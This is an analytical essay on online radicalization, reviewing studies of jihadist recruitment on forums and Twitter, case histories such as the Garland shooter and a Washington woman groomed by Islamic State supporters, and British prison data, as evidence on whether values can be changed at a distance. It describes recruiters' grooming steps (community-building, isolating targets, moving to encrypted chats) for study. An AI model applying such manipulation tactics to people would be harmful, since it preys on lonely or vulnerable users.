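# Online radicalization and leaderless conspiracy movements as evidence on remote value change

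## What changing values at a distance means and how it can be measured

Online radicalization is the process by which people come to hold extreme views, or to act on them, at least partly through what they read, watch and discuss on the internet. American neo-Nazis saw the potential of computer networks as early as 1983 (Meleagrou-Hitchens and Kaderbhai, 2017, *Research Perspectives on Online Radicalisation*). Wide public alarm came later, first about jihadist recruiters on social media, especially those of Islamic State, and then about QAnon, a conspiracy movement that grew up around anonymous posts. Critics also said that recommendation systems, the software that chooses what a platform's users see next, led people towards ever more extreme material.

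All these alarms share the suspicion that somebody or something can change what large numbers of people believe and value from far away and without physical force. That suspicion now extends to conversations with AI systems.

*Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961), the classic account of deliberate attempts to remake people, describes very different conditions. Its subject is the Chinese Communist programme that Western newspapers called brainwashing. In Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 40 people who had gone through the programme, 25 of them Westerners who had been in Chinese prisons. The programme combined confession, in which people exposed and renounced their past, with re-education in Communist doctrine. Lifton considered control of communication its most basic feature. The authorities controlled what prisoners saw, heard,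 read and wrote, and cellmates and officials watched them so closely that the control extended to their private thoughts.

Even so, it converted very few. Lifton counted one of the 25 Westerners as a truly successful convert, and three or four years after release most of them judged Communism more harshly than they had before prison. (He also thought that the experience left lasting fear and guilt, and that nobody who went through it quite shook off its picture of the world.)

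Few of the prisoners Lifton studied were converted, even under near-total control. That is weak evidence that posts and videos are unlikely to convert people who live at home, keep a job and a family, and can log off. The prisoners had not asked for Communist doctrine, whereas people online largely pick their own material, and a volunteer who already leans one way may be easier to move than a captive who does not.

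### Radicalization, values and indoctrination

Radicalization has no generally accepted definition. *The trouble with radicalization* (Neumann, 2013) starts from a minimal one, the process by which people become extremists, and argues that the trouble lies in the word "extremists." Extremism can refer to ideas, such as racial supremacy or the rejection of democracy, or to methods that disregard other people's lives and rights. Cognitive radicalization is a change in views, and behavioral radicalization is a change in actions. Official definitions differ on whether radicalization includes action. In 2009, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police required only a movement from moderate beliefs to extremist views, while the British government described a path from supporting terrorism to, in some cases, joining a terrorist group.

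People's actions often don't match their views. The terrorism researchers John Horgan and Randy Borum argue that extreme belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for terrorism, because radicals far outnumber terrorists and some terrorists care little for doctrine. Neumann would keep the concept of radicalization despite its ambiguity. Others choose a specific definition, so two studies of "radicalization" can count different people. *Rethinking Online Radicalization* (Whittaker, 2022) takes involvement in terrorism or violent extremist action as the end point. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) counts as cognitive radicalization only support for political violence, justification of it or willingness to use it, which excludes someone who despises democracy but opposes political violence.

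What counts as "extreme" also depends on the time and place, so saying that a person has radicalized does not mean that the person is wrong. Neumann's examples include free speech, which is a radical idea in North Korea, and the American abolitionists, whom mobs attacked as dangerous radicals.

Value change is a lasting change in what a person cares about or thinks right. Many psychologists follow Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as broad life goals, such as security, tradition and achievement, that each person ranks by importance. An attitude is narrower, since it is a like or dislike of a particular thing. A factual belief differs from both because it can be true or false.

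A man might come to believe, wrongly, that a local charity harms children, and want to shut it down by force. His factual belief and his attitude to the charity have changed, but his concern for children may not have. If he would no longer want to use force once he learned the truth, his values probably haven't changed. They have changed if he now thinks violence against such people is right whatever they did. The distinction is not always this clear, because one can nearly always posit a deeper, unchanged value beneath a new one. But that explanation could be given in any case, so it explains little.

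Values also change slowly. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues review earlier research in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*. Meaningful changes appeared when measurements were at least nine months apart, but the pattern was less clear over three months. An experiment that finds no change over a few weeks is therefore more a test of opinions and attitudes than of values.

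Indoctrination means instilling beliefs or values in a way that bypasses or disables a person's ability to question them. Philosophers of education disagree about what makes it wrong, and *Indoctrination* (Ranalli, 2022) sorts their theories by content, method and outcome. Content theories define indoctrination as teaching an ideology, which seems to condemn ordinary civics lessons because they promote democracy. Method theories object to getting people to believe something without letting them weigh it rationally. Yet indoctrinators often supply arguments and ready answers to objections, and any teacher must at first ask pupils to accept some principles of reasoning on trust. Outcome theories look at the resulting state of mind, usually a dogmatic refusal to consider challenges. They have trouble with the pupil who dogmatically believes that the Earth is round, which seems harmless.

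Siegel (2009), in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*, also describes a traditional theory that identifies indoctrination by the teacher's intention, but he defends one that identifies it by its outcome. He disagrees with the philosophers Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena about which outcome matters. They think it is closed-mindedness, in which a person is too attached to a belief to give contrary reasons fair weight. Siegel thinks the more basic fault is a habit of holding beliefs without regard to evidence.

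The choice of theory affects how we judge online movements. A recommendation system doesn't intend to convert anyone, so it could never be at fault under a theory based on intention, but it could be under one based on outcomes. A movement whose members do their own "research" and exchange arguments all day seems blameless under a crude theory based on method, but may look terrible under Siegel's.

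The philosopher Sonia Maria Pavel doubts that any neutral criterion can identify indoctrination. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (2026), published on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, she argues that all education works partly through processes nobody can subject to rational scrutiny, such as learning a first language, absorbing family habits and seeing the flag on the classroom wall. In her view, any definition will therefore cover too much, and people who use the word end up judging content while pretending not to. Her argument is strong against a sharp line between schooling and indoctrination but weaker against differences of degree, and the prison Lifton described is very different from a syllabus. Still, it is a good reason to separate the question of whether something changed a person's values from the question of whether the change was wrong.

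### Self-selection and influence

The influence effect of some content is the change in a person that would not have happened without exposure to it. It is hard to establish because people seek out content they already lean towards. This self-selection makes viewers differ from non-viewers even if the content changes nobody.

Bardi and colleagues tried to separate the two in ordinary life. They followed new police recruits, psychology and business students, and Polish migrants to Britain, measuring their values soon after they started or arrived and again later. In all three groups, people's values already fitted the new setting at the first measurement. Values then moved towards the setting most clearly among the migrants, whose work, friends, language and public services had all changed at once. The researchers had expected roughly this, because a police officer who values independence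 can still pursue it in hobbies, while a migrant has fewer parts of life unaffected by the move.

None of these people had joined an extremist movement. Still, the result suggests that people whose lives change only in what they see on their phones will mostly keep the same values, unless the online group also takes over the rest of their lives.

Self-selection alone can produce a strong association between watching extremist channels and holding extreme views. In an invented example, a video platform has 100,000 users, 1% of whom already hold extreme views, and its extremist channels change nobody's views. The channels are watched by 60% of the users with extreme views and 0.5% of everyone else.

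| | Extreme views | Other views | Total | Share extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 600 | 495 | 1,095 | 55% |
| Non-viewers | 400 | 98,505 | 98,905 | 0.4% |
| All users | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

Viewers are over 130 times as likely as non-viewers to hold extreme views, and the correlation between watching and extremity is about 0.57 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), even though watching has influenced no one.

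Suppose the channels convert 2% of the 495 other viewers, or about ten people. The extreme share rises from 54.8% to 55.7% among viewers and from 1% to 1.01% among all users, changes too small for an ordinary survey to detect. Yet even one convert who turns violent can do a great deal of harm, and at the same rates a platform with a billion users would produce about 100,000 converts. The channels might also affect the 600 viewers who were extreme from the start, by keeping them extreme or by moving them from views to action. A count of converts doesn't measure either effect.

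### What each kind of study can show

Case files (court records, police investigations and interviews) show what happened to particular people, often in great detail and sometimes right up to an attack. But researchers select these cases by their outcome. A researcher who studied only the ten converts would find that all ten had watched the channels, but would miss the 485 viewers who watched and did not change. People may also misreport in interviews how the media affected them. Wolfowicz and colleagues describe research in which imprisoned terrorism offenders said that the media had little effect on their own beliefs but a large effect on other people's.

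Surveys reach people who took no action, and can measure their exposure, beliefs, attitudes and, with the right questions, values. But a single survey cannot show which of these came first. Following the same people over time helps establish the order, though something else in their lives may have caused both the exposure and the change.

In an audit study, researchers record what a platform recommends to accounts they control. Some of these are sock puppets, automated accounts trained to look like users with certain tastes. Audits have no human subjects, so even a perfect one can't measure whether the recommendations change anyone's beliefs.

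Only a randomized experiment deals with self-selection directly, because it assigns people to the exposure at random. Any later difference between the groups should then be due to the exposure or to luck. Researchers often express the result in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. An effect of 0.08 standard deviations would put the average exposed person at about the 53rd percentile of the unexposed group.

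That is the figure Wolfowicz and colleagues calculated from the four experimental studies they could find up to August 2020. These studies tested how a single exposure to media that might radicalize affected cognitive radicalization. The uncertainty range, −0.03 to 0.19, includes no effect. In the observational studies, passive exposure to radical content online correlated at 0.24 with cognitive radicalization and 0.23 with behavioral radicalization. Active exposure, such as seeking out or posting the material, correlated at 0.22 with cognitive radicalization and 0.28 with behavioral radicalization. Watching television in general had about zero correlation with cognitive radicalization.

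The figures 0.08 and 0.24 are not directly comparable, so they don't show that real life has three times the effect of the laboratory. They are on different scales, and the laboratory exposure was a single viewing, while the real-life exposure was closer to a habit. The invented platform also produced a correlation more than twice as large as 0.24 without any influence. Wolfowicz and colleagues rate most of the studies as low in quality.

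Averages can hide changes at the extremes in experiments too. If everybody moved by 0.08 standard deviations on a bell-shaped scale, the share of people beyond a line that 1% had previously crossed would rise to about 1.24%, which is nearly a quarter more extremists. If instead ten people in 100,000 each moved by three standard deviations, the average would shift by only 0.0003 standard deviations, which no experiment would detect. Counting extremists would not help much either. If researchers could give half of the 100,000 users access to the channels and shut out the other half, the extreme share would differ between the groups by 0.01 percentage points, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.06 points.

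Some people in experiments also don't follow their instructions. Suppose researchers offer to pay 1,000 people to leave a platform for a month and only 600 do. Comparing those 600 with the control group would reintroduce self-selection, because people who comply differ from people who don't. The intention-to-treat effect avoids this by comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, regardless of who actually left. If leaving moved the 600 by 0.10 standard deviations and the other 400 did not change, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.06. This is the right number for judging the offer as a policy, but it understates the effect of leaving on those who left.

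### Why these cases, and whether they fit

Few precedents can help us judge whether AI systems could change what large numbers of people value. The closest seem to be online jihadist recruitment, QAnon and recommendation systems, because each reached very many people through a screen, without physically confining them, and allegedly changed something deeper than what they bought or how they voted. Whether these cases really are close still has to be tested, and the comparison could fail in more than one way.

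Radicalization that looks remote may have happened partly in person, as when a recruiter chats with someone online for months and then passes him to a friend in the same town. Whittaker argues that online and offline life have merged so far that "online radicalization" no longer describes a separate phenomenon, and points to American supporters of Islamic State who were active in both. He also finds little evidence for the old assumption that propaganda alone radicalizes its audience. Meleagrou-Hitchens and Kaderbhai found broad agreement in research from 2006 to 2016 that the internet makes a path to violence faster and easier but does not generally cause it alone, although they add that much of this research rested on thin evidence.

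These movements may not have changed their members' values much. If they mainly gathered people who already agreed with them, they are poor evidence that anyone can change values at a distance, and better evidence that one can find, connect and mobilize people who already hold such values.

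## Jihadist recruitment online, 2001 to 2017

In the first years after the September 11, 2001 attacks, people who wanted jihadist material online usually had to go looking for it. Al-Qaeda and similar groups ran official websites, where leaders decided what appeared and sympathizers could read documents and find contacts. *The impact of digital communications technology on radicalization and recruitment* (Meleagrou-Hitchens, Alexander and Kaderbhai, 2017) describes how forums and chat rooms, some password-protected, then replaced these websites as the main places for propaganda. Public social media followed, and then encrypted messaging apps.

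Forums let readers reply. Because users were anonymous, newcomers could ask about subjects they would have been embarrassed to raise in person, and regulars could pose as experts when they answered. The forums were busiest in Arabic, and the researcher Aaron Zelin found the English-language ones far less active. Major jihadist forums of all kinds declined between 2009 and 2013.

Anwar al-Awlaki, a Yemeni-American preacher who joined al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, reached English speakers through recorded lectures he put online and *Inspire*, an English-language magazine he helped produce. He taught that spreading propaganda online was a form of jihad nearly equal to fighting, which made it easier to take part. Jarret Brachman and Alix Levine suggest that this could push some people further, because those who are much bolder online than offline feel the mismatch, and a few resolve it by acting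 out their online identity. This conjecture about how people move from views to actions fits some attackers, but it would need testing on the many people who talk boldly online and never act.

Al-Awlaki also exchanged emails with Westerners and helped to plan an attack with at least one of them, but he could have given few of his listeners that kind of attention. In 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, said that al-Qaeda's sympathizers had to email *Inspire* and hope that al-Awlaki would reply. For Islamic State's sympathizers, he said, "the terrorist is in your pocket." *ISIS in America* (Vidino and Hughes, 2015), a study of American recruits, quotes the remark.

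### The dispute over leaderless jihad

Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, thought the forums had changed the structure of terrorism. *The old Al Qaeda has faded* (Sageman, 2008) summarizes his book *Leaderless Jihad* for newspaper readers. He divides radicalization into four parts: moral outrage, a belief that the West is waging war on Islam, a sense that this war explains one's own everyday grievances, and mobilization through a network. The networks had once been cliques of friends who met in person and hardened each other's views, but he wrote that online forums had begun to replace them over the previous two or three years. He thought Al-Qaeda's core was largely contained and that the main danger now came from small groups of young Westerners who organized themselves.

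The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman attacked Sageman's book in a *Foreign Affairs* review, *The Myth of Grass-Roots Terrorism* (2008). He cited an American intelligence estimate from July 2007 that al-Qaeda's leaders had regained a haven in Pakistan and were still planning major attacks. The head of Britain's domestic intelligence service had said in 2006 that she knew of nearly 30 plots, often with links to al-Qaeda in Pakistan. Hoffman also complained that Sageman barely explained how he had collected his profiles of more than 500 terrorists.

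Sageman replied that he had called homegrown groups the main threat, not the only one, and that he had never declared al-Qaeda's core dead. Hoffman answered that al-Qaeda's leaders had directed the London bombings of July 2005 and the 2006 plot against transatlantic airliners, both of which had looked more homegrown at first. Hoffman's argument about those plots was stronger, but "myth" was too strong a word for homegrown groups, since he wanted governments to disrupt their recruitment.

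Their quarrel was mostly about who gave the orders. Sageman's claim about the internet matters more for whether people can change others at a distance. Tucker (2010), in *Jihad Dramatically Transformed*, checked that claim against the six terrorism cases Sageman had offered as proof. In two of them, Sageman had shown only that the terrorists took a document or instructions from the internet. In the other four, they communicated both online and in person, and only in one, a German bomb plot, had they first met online. Sageman had also written that feelings formed online are stronger by almost every measure than feelings formed offline. The one article he cited reported only that, in two experiments, people who first met online liked each other more than people who first met face to face.

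Tucker added data that American forces had captured in Iraq on 177 foreign fighters from the Middle East and North Africa. About 97% had met their recruitment coordinator through friends, family or religious contacts, and only 3.4% mentioned the internet. These figures show how the men joined the war, but they are much weaker evidence of what made them want to go, since a man could have watched videos for a year before a friend introduced him to a coordinator.

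Tucker's evidence is enough to reject the claim that online contact had replaced meeting in person by 2008. By 2015, however, the terrorism researcher J. M. Berger judged that online recruitment had overtaken physical recruitment in the United States. Recruiters worked in person more in Europe than in the United States, and more still near Islamic State's territory. Sageman's claim may only have been premature, at least for the United States.

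### How Islamic State supporters worked on a target

Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014 and proclaimed a caliphate, a state that claimed authority over all Muslims. Berger and a colleague counted at least 46,000 Twitter accounts that supported it around October 2014. Twitter suspended many of them, but about a year later Berger still put the number at 40,000 or more, of which perhaps 2,000 posted mainly in English. To see how supporters recruited, he followed about 1,600 accounts, including recruiters, other supporters and the people they talked to. Meleagrou-Hitchens and colleagues treat his October 2015 account of this work as a detailed description of online recruitment. According to Berger, recruiters chose among the elements he described, so not every target went through all of them.

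Either the recruiter or the potential recruit could make first contact. Recruiters followed both radical and ordinary Muslim accounts, looking for people who might be receptive, and sometimes opened with a reply to a post about a pet or a meal. They also posted on angry public controversies, such as the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, though Berger saw little evidence that this worked. Other people approached Islamic State supporters themselves, often after mainstream news coverage had first interested them in the group. Supporters answered their questions in a friendly way and waited for an opening.

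The supporters then formed a small community around the target. Recruiters often posted 50 or 60 times a day, and a few posted more than 250 times, so the target could find someone to talk to at any hour. Some were volunteers with no formal tie to the group, but conversations that got past first contact usually included at least one formal member, and often four or five.

Recruiters soon encouraged targets to withdraw from everyone else. They cited a religious doctrine of loyalty to Muslims and disavowal of non-Muslims, and described mainstream Muslims as misguided or as traitors to the faith. Some discouraged targets from going to mosques, where they might have heard other views. Abuse from anti-Muslim users unintentionally helped the recruiters, because it seemed to confirm what they said about the outside world.

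At some point the conversation moved to private or encrypted messages, where neither the police nor researchers could easily follow it. Recruiters then worked out whether the target was most likely to campaign on social media, move to Islamic State territory or commit violence at home, and encouraged that. They generally preferred emigration, because the group wanted families and professionals as well as fighters. They urged people who could not travel to carry out attacks. Berger found circumstantial signs that they also steered people they distrusted towards acting alone, which put fewer of the group's members at risk.

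Berger noted that even on the most generous estimate, Islamic State's supporters were a fraction of one percent of Twitter's users. He added that most people who posted in its favor would never act, and that recruiters seldom gave anyone specific guidance. His study measured what recruiters and targets posted in public. It did not measure the targets' beliefs or values before and after contact, or compare them with similar people whom nobody had approached. The study is therefore good evidence of how recruiters operated, but it does little to show how well their method worked.

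### Elton Simpson

On May 3, 2015, Elton Simpson and Nadir Soofi opened fire outside a contest for drawings of the Prophet Muhammad in Garland, Texas, and died there. Simpson had been in contact with many Islamic State supporters on Twitter, so he is an obvious candidate for a case of remote radicalization.

Simpson's history counts against it. VICE News reported that in 2006 the FBI asked an informant to pose as a recent convert and befriend Simpson, who attended a mosque in Phoenix. The informant recorded more than 1,000 hours of their conversations between 2007 and 2009, according to BuzzFeed News' *The Garland, Texas, Shooters' Quiet Path To Violent Jihad*. In one, Simpson mentioned "brothers from Somalia" and said it was time to leave for "the battlefield." The Los Angeles Times' *One Texas cartoon contest gunman was American convert to Islam* (2015) recounts from court records that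 he had also known a US Navy sailor who went to prison for leaking information to the operators of a jihadist website. In 2010, federal prosecutors charged Simpson with lying to the FBI about going to Somalia to fight. The judge found him guilty of lying but thought there was too little evidence to connect the lie to international terrorism.

According to Vidino and Hughes, Simpson had been involved in jihadist activity for over a decade when he joined the online community of Islamic State sympathizers, a few months before the attack. It is unclear who wrote to whom first, but a small community formed around him. It included Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had joined Islamic State in Syria, and Mohamed Abdullahi Hassan, known as Miski, who had left Minneapolis as a teenager to fight in Somalia. ABC News reported in *The American Terror Recruiter's Link to Texas Shooting* that Miski was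 in close and repeated contact with Simpson for months. Simpson may also have talked privately with Hussain.

The isolation stage is harder to find in Simpson's case. He already had a circle and a long-standing commitment, so recruiters had less to cut him off from. But strangers mocked him about the contest in the days before the attack, the kind of abuse that Berger thought useful to recruiters.

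On April 23, Miski praised the men who had murdered staff of the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, called on "brothers" in the United States to do their part and linked to the Garland event, as quoted in MPR News' *Somali militant from Minneapolis urged Texas attack in advance* (2015). Three days later, another supporter told Simpson that he really had to do it, in reply to a comment that has since disappeared. Around April 28, Simpson asked about a vision involving a sword, writing to an account that offered to have dreams interpreted. An American who was only pretending to support Islamic State made one of the last public calls for an attack. Shortly before the shooting, what seems to have been Simpson's account pledged allegiance to the group's leader.

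These contacts may well have affected whether, when and where Simpson acted. They can't have given him the wish to fight, because he had expressed it to the informant about six years earlier. His case is therefore some evidence of influence on behavior but almost no evidence of a change in values.

### "Alex"

One of the account holders who had briefly exchanged messages with Simpson also served as a witness when a Sunday school teacher in rural Washington State converted to Islam. Rukmini Callimachi, who called the teacher Alex, told her story in The New York Times' *How a young American fell in love with Daesh* (an Arabic name for Islamic State). She drew on interviews and on months of private messages that Alex and her family had shared.

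Alex was 23, had dropped out of college, lived with her grandparents among wheat fields and was often lonely. In August 2014 she learned from a news alert that Islamic State had beheaded the journalist James Foley. She had never heard of him or of the group. Horrified and curious, she looked on Twitter for people who agreed with the killing, to understand why anyone would do it. They answered politely and asked about her family and her plans.

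A man who said he was a fighter in Syria was soon chatting with Alex for hours a day. He sent her to Bible passages to argue that Jesus was a prophet and not God. Alex asked her pastor about the Trinity, and she said he ushered her out after 15 minutes and told her to trust in the mystery. When the fighter vanished, a man in England who called himself Faisal took over. He talked with her most days, sometimes from three in the afternoon until ten at night, which was nearly dawn for him. Callimachi called it "very much a courtship" in an interview with MPR News (2015) and said that Alex had fallen in love with the recruiter. Alex described the conversations as strictly platonic.

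Alex's new friends sent money, chocolate, headscarves and books. On December 28 she declared her conversion on Twitter, and her following doubled within hours. When she found a mosque five miles from her home, Faisal, who had learned that its committee had publicly disavowed Islamic State, talked her out of going. In February, supporters told her to stop following her Christian friends, and one accused her of being a spy. People she thought of as friends began to block her. A few days earlier she had been trying to break off contact, but now she begged them to keep her and offered her password so they could check her messages. She wrote that she was "about 92% sure that being Muslim saved my life."

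Then Faisal suggested that Alex meet him in Austria, with her 11-year-old brother as chaperone, to marry a man he knew. He never mentioned Syria, but she understood that she would end up there. She did not go. In March her grandmother confronted Faisal over Skype, and he replied that he and his friends did not support terrorism and that the marriage offer had been a joke. The family took over Alex's accounts but forgot one, which she used to write to Faisal again, although she no longer trusted him. They were still in touch months later.

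Alex changed far more during these months than Simpson did. She gave up her belief in the divinity of Jesus, took up daily prayer and came to think that the media had misrepresented Islamic State. Many people convert without any sympathy for violence, so her conversion does not itself amount to radicalization. Vidino and Hughes call her a full-fledged believer in the group's ideology. That seems too strong, because she was most attached to the companionship, questioned the beheadings, found some of the stricter teachings silly and tried to leave.

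Her case also shows how much work the method took. People using several dozen accounts spent thousands of hours on her over more than six months, and she did not leave home. They were competing with people who lived with her and could see her awake before dawn with her tablet. Strangers on Twitter had also warned her, including a former extremist recruiter who recognized the arguments from his own past.

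### Directing attackers from abroad

Some Islamic State members not only encouraged people in other countries to carry out attacks but also helped them do so. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens (2017), in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*, call these members virtual entrepreneurs, because they might act as planner, adviser, matchmaker or confidant. Using court filings and interviews, the two researchers counted 38 plots and attacks inspired by Islamic State in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017, of which at least eight (21%) involved online contact with a virtual entrepreneur. Such contact was more common in Europe, where the terrorism researcher Petter Nesser and colleagues found online instruction from Islamic State's networks in 19 of 38 plots and attacks from 2014 to October 2016.

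Like most counts drawn from case files, both leave out everyone who talked to the same men and did nothing. In the American cases, the plotters had often made contact first. Munir Abdulkader of Ohio had supported Islamic State on Twitter for months before he contacted Junaid Hussain. Emanuel Lutchman of New York found his contact's details in one of the group's publications. Another man wrote to Hussain to ask whether a friend's planned attack was religiously permissible, a question he might once have taken to a cleric.

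The relationship still made a difference. Abdulkader had wanted to travel to Syria, but according to the prosecutor, Hussain helped turn him towards an attack at home. Lutchman wanted to go to Libya, but his contact told him he had to prove himself in America first. Both men already supported the group, but they changed their plans after someone they admired gave them attention, approval and a reason. But Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton of Minnesota, who had spent months debating with Islamic State members online, refused when Hussain and a colleague asked him to carry out an attack.

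### Were the recruits already looking?

All this fits the less alarming explanation that online recruiters mostly met people who were already looking for them. Simpson, Abdulkader and Lutchman had radical sympathies before they met the men who encouraged them. Bill Durodié and Ng Sue Chia, two skeptics whom Meleagrou-Hitchens and colleagues discuss, argue that people come to the internet already full of ideas, assumptions and emotions. Tucker compared jihadist recruitment with ordinary internet use, which research has found tends to make active people more active and leaves the rest as they were.

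If this is right, recruiters mattered mainly because they were easy to find. That could still have led to deaths, since a man with violent sympathies and no contacts might act only once he had a sympathetic adviser available day and night. But the recruiter would have given him an opportunity and some nerve without changing his values.

Alex's case does not fit this explanation easily. She too went looking, but she wanted to understand something that appalled her, and someone who seeks out a group does not necessarily lean towards it. Vidino and Hughes found that many of the Americans charged in Islamic State cases had no previous history of radical views or activities. This supports the idea that recruiters changed some people, although some of those charged may have had a history that nobody noticed. Those charged are also an unusual selection of sympathizers, since 55% of them were arrested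 in operations that used an informant or an undercover agent.

Some recruits also seem to have kept their values but acquired new beliefs about what those values required. Many of the cases Vidino and Hughes examined began with compassion for Syrian civilians whom Bashar al-Assad's government was killing. A person moved by pictures of the killings might come to accept that only jihadist groups were defending the victims, and then that a good Muslim had to join them. After the caliphate was declared, the motives appeared to shift towards religious duty and the chance to build an ideal society, which looks more like a change in values. Others wanted company or an identity more than any doctrine. Ariel Bradley, who grew up in an evangelical family in Tennessee and moved to Syria with her husband, had been by turns a Christian, a socialist, an atheist and a Muslim. A friend thought her beliefs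 changed to match those of whichever man she was interested in. Vidino and Hughes suspect another extremist movement might have suited her equally well.

Berger does not say how many people the recruiters approached without success. In one example he quotes, a supporter demanded to know where a conservative Muslim's loyalty lay after the man had posted about everyday issues, and the man appears to have ignored the supporter. Without a count of such failures, it is impossible to say whether Alex's months of conversation were typical of what recruiters could do to a curious stranger or a rare success with a very lonely one.

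## What case files and interviews show about the internet's part, 2013 to 2026

Researchers have no count of the recruiters' failures, which are harder to measure, but they have estimated what share of the people who joined Islamic State or were convicted of terrorism were radicalized through the internet alone. The figures range from about 2% to more than a quarter, largely because "alone" can mean different things. A man who only watches videos and a man who talks for months with a recruiter he never meets could both be counted as cases of online radicalization.

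### How often the internet was enough

*Radicalisation in the digital era* (von Behr, Reding and colleagues at the policy institute RAND, 2013) studied 15 people in Britain. Nine had terrorism convictions, one was a former al-Qaeda member, and five were in Channel, a government programme for people the police considered vulnerable to violent extremism. The researchers interviewed police investigators and some of the 15, and used trial evidence and computer records.

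All 15 people in the study had used the internet for information, propaganda or contact with other extremists. Most had also done things offline that could have helped to radicalize them, and the researchers reported that all 15 had been in contact with other people, online or in person. One of them, labeled A1 in the study, had received a disc of extremist material at a conference and had influenced another, A2, although newspapers had written that both radicalized entirely online. A terrorist facilitator from Pakistan met A10 at a mosque in Dewsbury before grooming him online. A4 already held his views when he went from mosque to mosque looking for people who shared them, and he turned to the internet after finding none.

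The police helped choose the 15, and RAND calls them a convenience sample. Even if a random sample of that size included nobody who had radicalized without human contact, the true share of such people could be as high as about 18%.

*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) had a much larger sample but less detail on each person. It used news reports and court documents to study 223 people convicted of terrorism in the United Kingdom, or who died carrying out an attack there, between 1990 and 2014. In 61% of cases it found online activity connected with the person's radicalization or planning. It also found that 29% of the people had communicated online with other radicals, and 14% had chosen violence after seeing something online. Few cases happened entirely online.

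One apparent exception is Roshonara Choudhry, who stabbed the British MP Stephen Timms in May 2010. She told the police that a YouTube video of the jihadist preacher Abdullah Azzam had made her understand that "even women are supposed to fight." Prosecutors reviewed her case several times for links to extremist networks, and RAND treats her as one of the few people who did radicalize alone online. By her own account, the video changed what she thought her religion required of her. What she had watched and believed before then matters just as much, and Gill and colleagues could seldom establish that for the people in their sample. Their conclusion that many went online to have their beliefs reinforced, not changed, is plausible, but their data show what people did better than what they had believed beforehand.

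Whittaker found even heavier internet use among Islamic State's American supporters. For *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States* (Whittaker, 2021), he built files on 231 of them, mostly from court documents, and found that 92% had used the internet to contact sympathizers or to learn and plan. About nine in ten American adults use the internet, so this figure is less striking than it sounds. People with an online network usually had an offline one too, and their odds of having one were about seven times those of people without an online network.

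But some of those offline contacts worked for the FBI. Whittaker counted undercover agents in a person's network because he wanted to record whom people believed they were dealing with. Emanuel Lutchman, the New York man whose Islamic State contact told him to prove himself in America, planned his attack in meetings with three undercover agents. In a case like his, the person may have an offline network only because the police had already noticed him.

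Another reason to be careful with the overlap between online and offline contact is that Gill, Whittaker and their colleagues recorded a behavior as absent if they found no mention of it in their sources. Longer files tend to contain more details of every kind, so online and offline contact would appear together in the data even if neither made the other more likely.

Online and offline activity did overlap in many individual cases, though. In his later article, Whittaker describes interviews with 44 current and former Islamists in Germany and Austria, who watched propaganda online, talked about it with friends and preachers, and went home to watch what those people had recommended. A group in Minnesota that hoped to join Islamic State sat in a circle and passed their devices around. Elton Simpson's group in Arizona watched execution videos together before the Garland attack, so even his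 viewing was partly social.

The lowest figure for radicalization through the internet alone comes from a study by Hamid and Ariza, which Whittaker also reports. They classified 439 jihadist attackers from eight Western countries and judged that 238 had radicalized mostly offline and 77 mostly online. Another eight, about 2%, were "online asocial" cases, the category closest to radicalizing alone online.

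Speckhard and Ellenberg (2020) answer yes to the question in their title, *Is Internet Recruitment Enough to Seduce a Vulnerable Individual Into Terrorism?* They analyzed 236 interviews that Anne Speckhard had conducted with people who joined Islamic State or tried to. Of these, 35 men (17.7% of the men) and eight women (21.1% of the women) said they had travelled to Syria or Iraq because of online recruitment alone. The share is higher among people who had to travel, because some of the 236 already lived in Syria or Iraq. The article's other percentages imply that at most about 153 interviewees came from elsewhere, so the 43 who cited online recruitment alone make up at least 28% of that group.

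But Speckhard and Ellenberg include messages from friends and relatives who had already joined in their count of online recruitment. They don't separate people recruited this way, such as a man who follows his brother to Syria after WhatsApp messages, from those who knew nobody in the group. They also don't explain what drew in the 119 interviewees who reported no online recruitment, although many of them presumably lived in or near the territory that Islamic State took over.

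Some of the interviews describe strangers changing a person's idea of what was right. A Pakistani man the article calls Abu Islam worked in the petroleum industry and had not practised his religion until he was 36. He went online to find out why people waged jihad and got to know a recruiter who said he had come to Syria from Canada. For at least two months, the recruiter told him that moving to the caliphate was his first duty and that staying away was a great sin. Abu Islam was afraid but agreed to go at least as far as Turkey.

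He told this story afterward, and people who have left Islamic State or been captured have good reason to say they were misled. Still, it is hard to read his account as describing a recruiter who only gave directions to a willing fighter.

### The British prison studies

The best British evidence comes from reports that psychologists and probation officers write about convicted extremists. The assessors could see restricted files and interviewed the offender in 81% of cases. The first study of the reports, *Exploring the role of the Internet in radicalisation and offending* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2021), covered 235 people, only 29 of whom had radicalized mainly online. *The Internet and radicalisation pathways* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2022) extended the analysis to 437 people in England and Wales, using reports completed up to December 2021.

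| | Mainly online | Both | Mainly offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 108 | 204 | 125 |
| Classed as lone offenders | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| Had a previous conviction | 28% | 30% | 52% |
| Strong signs of mental health problems, neurodivergence or personality disorder | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Attackers | 17 (16%) | 65 (32%) | 55 (44%) |
| Attackers who completed their plot | 18% | 22% | 58% |

About a quarter of the 437 had therefore radicalized mainly online, and the share grew. Among people sentenced before 2007, 8% had radicalized at least partly online, compared with 92% of those sentenced between 2019 and 2021. In those three years, radicalizing mainly online was the most common route. Kenyon and colleagues argue that this contradicts Gill and Whittaker's view that online and offline radicalization can't usefully be separated. They have a point, because the distinction is hard to call false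 when 85% of one category were lone offenders and 86% of another belonged to groups of four or more.

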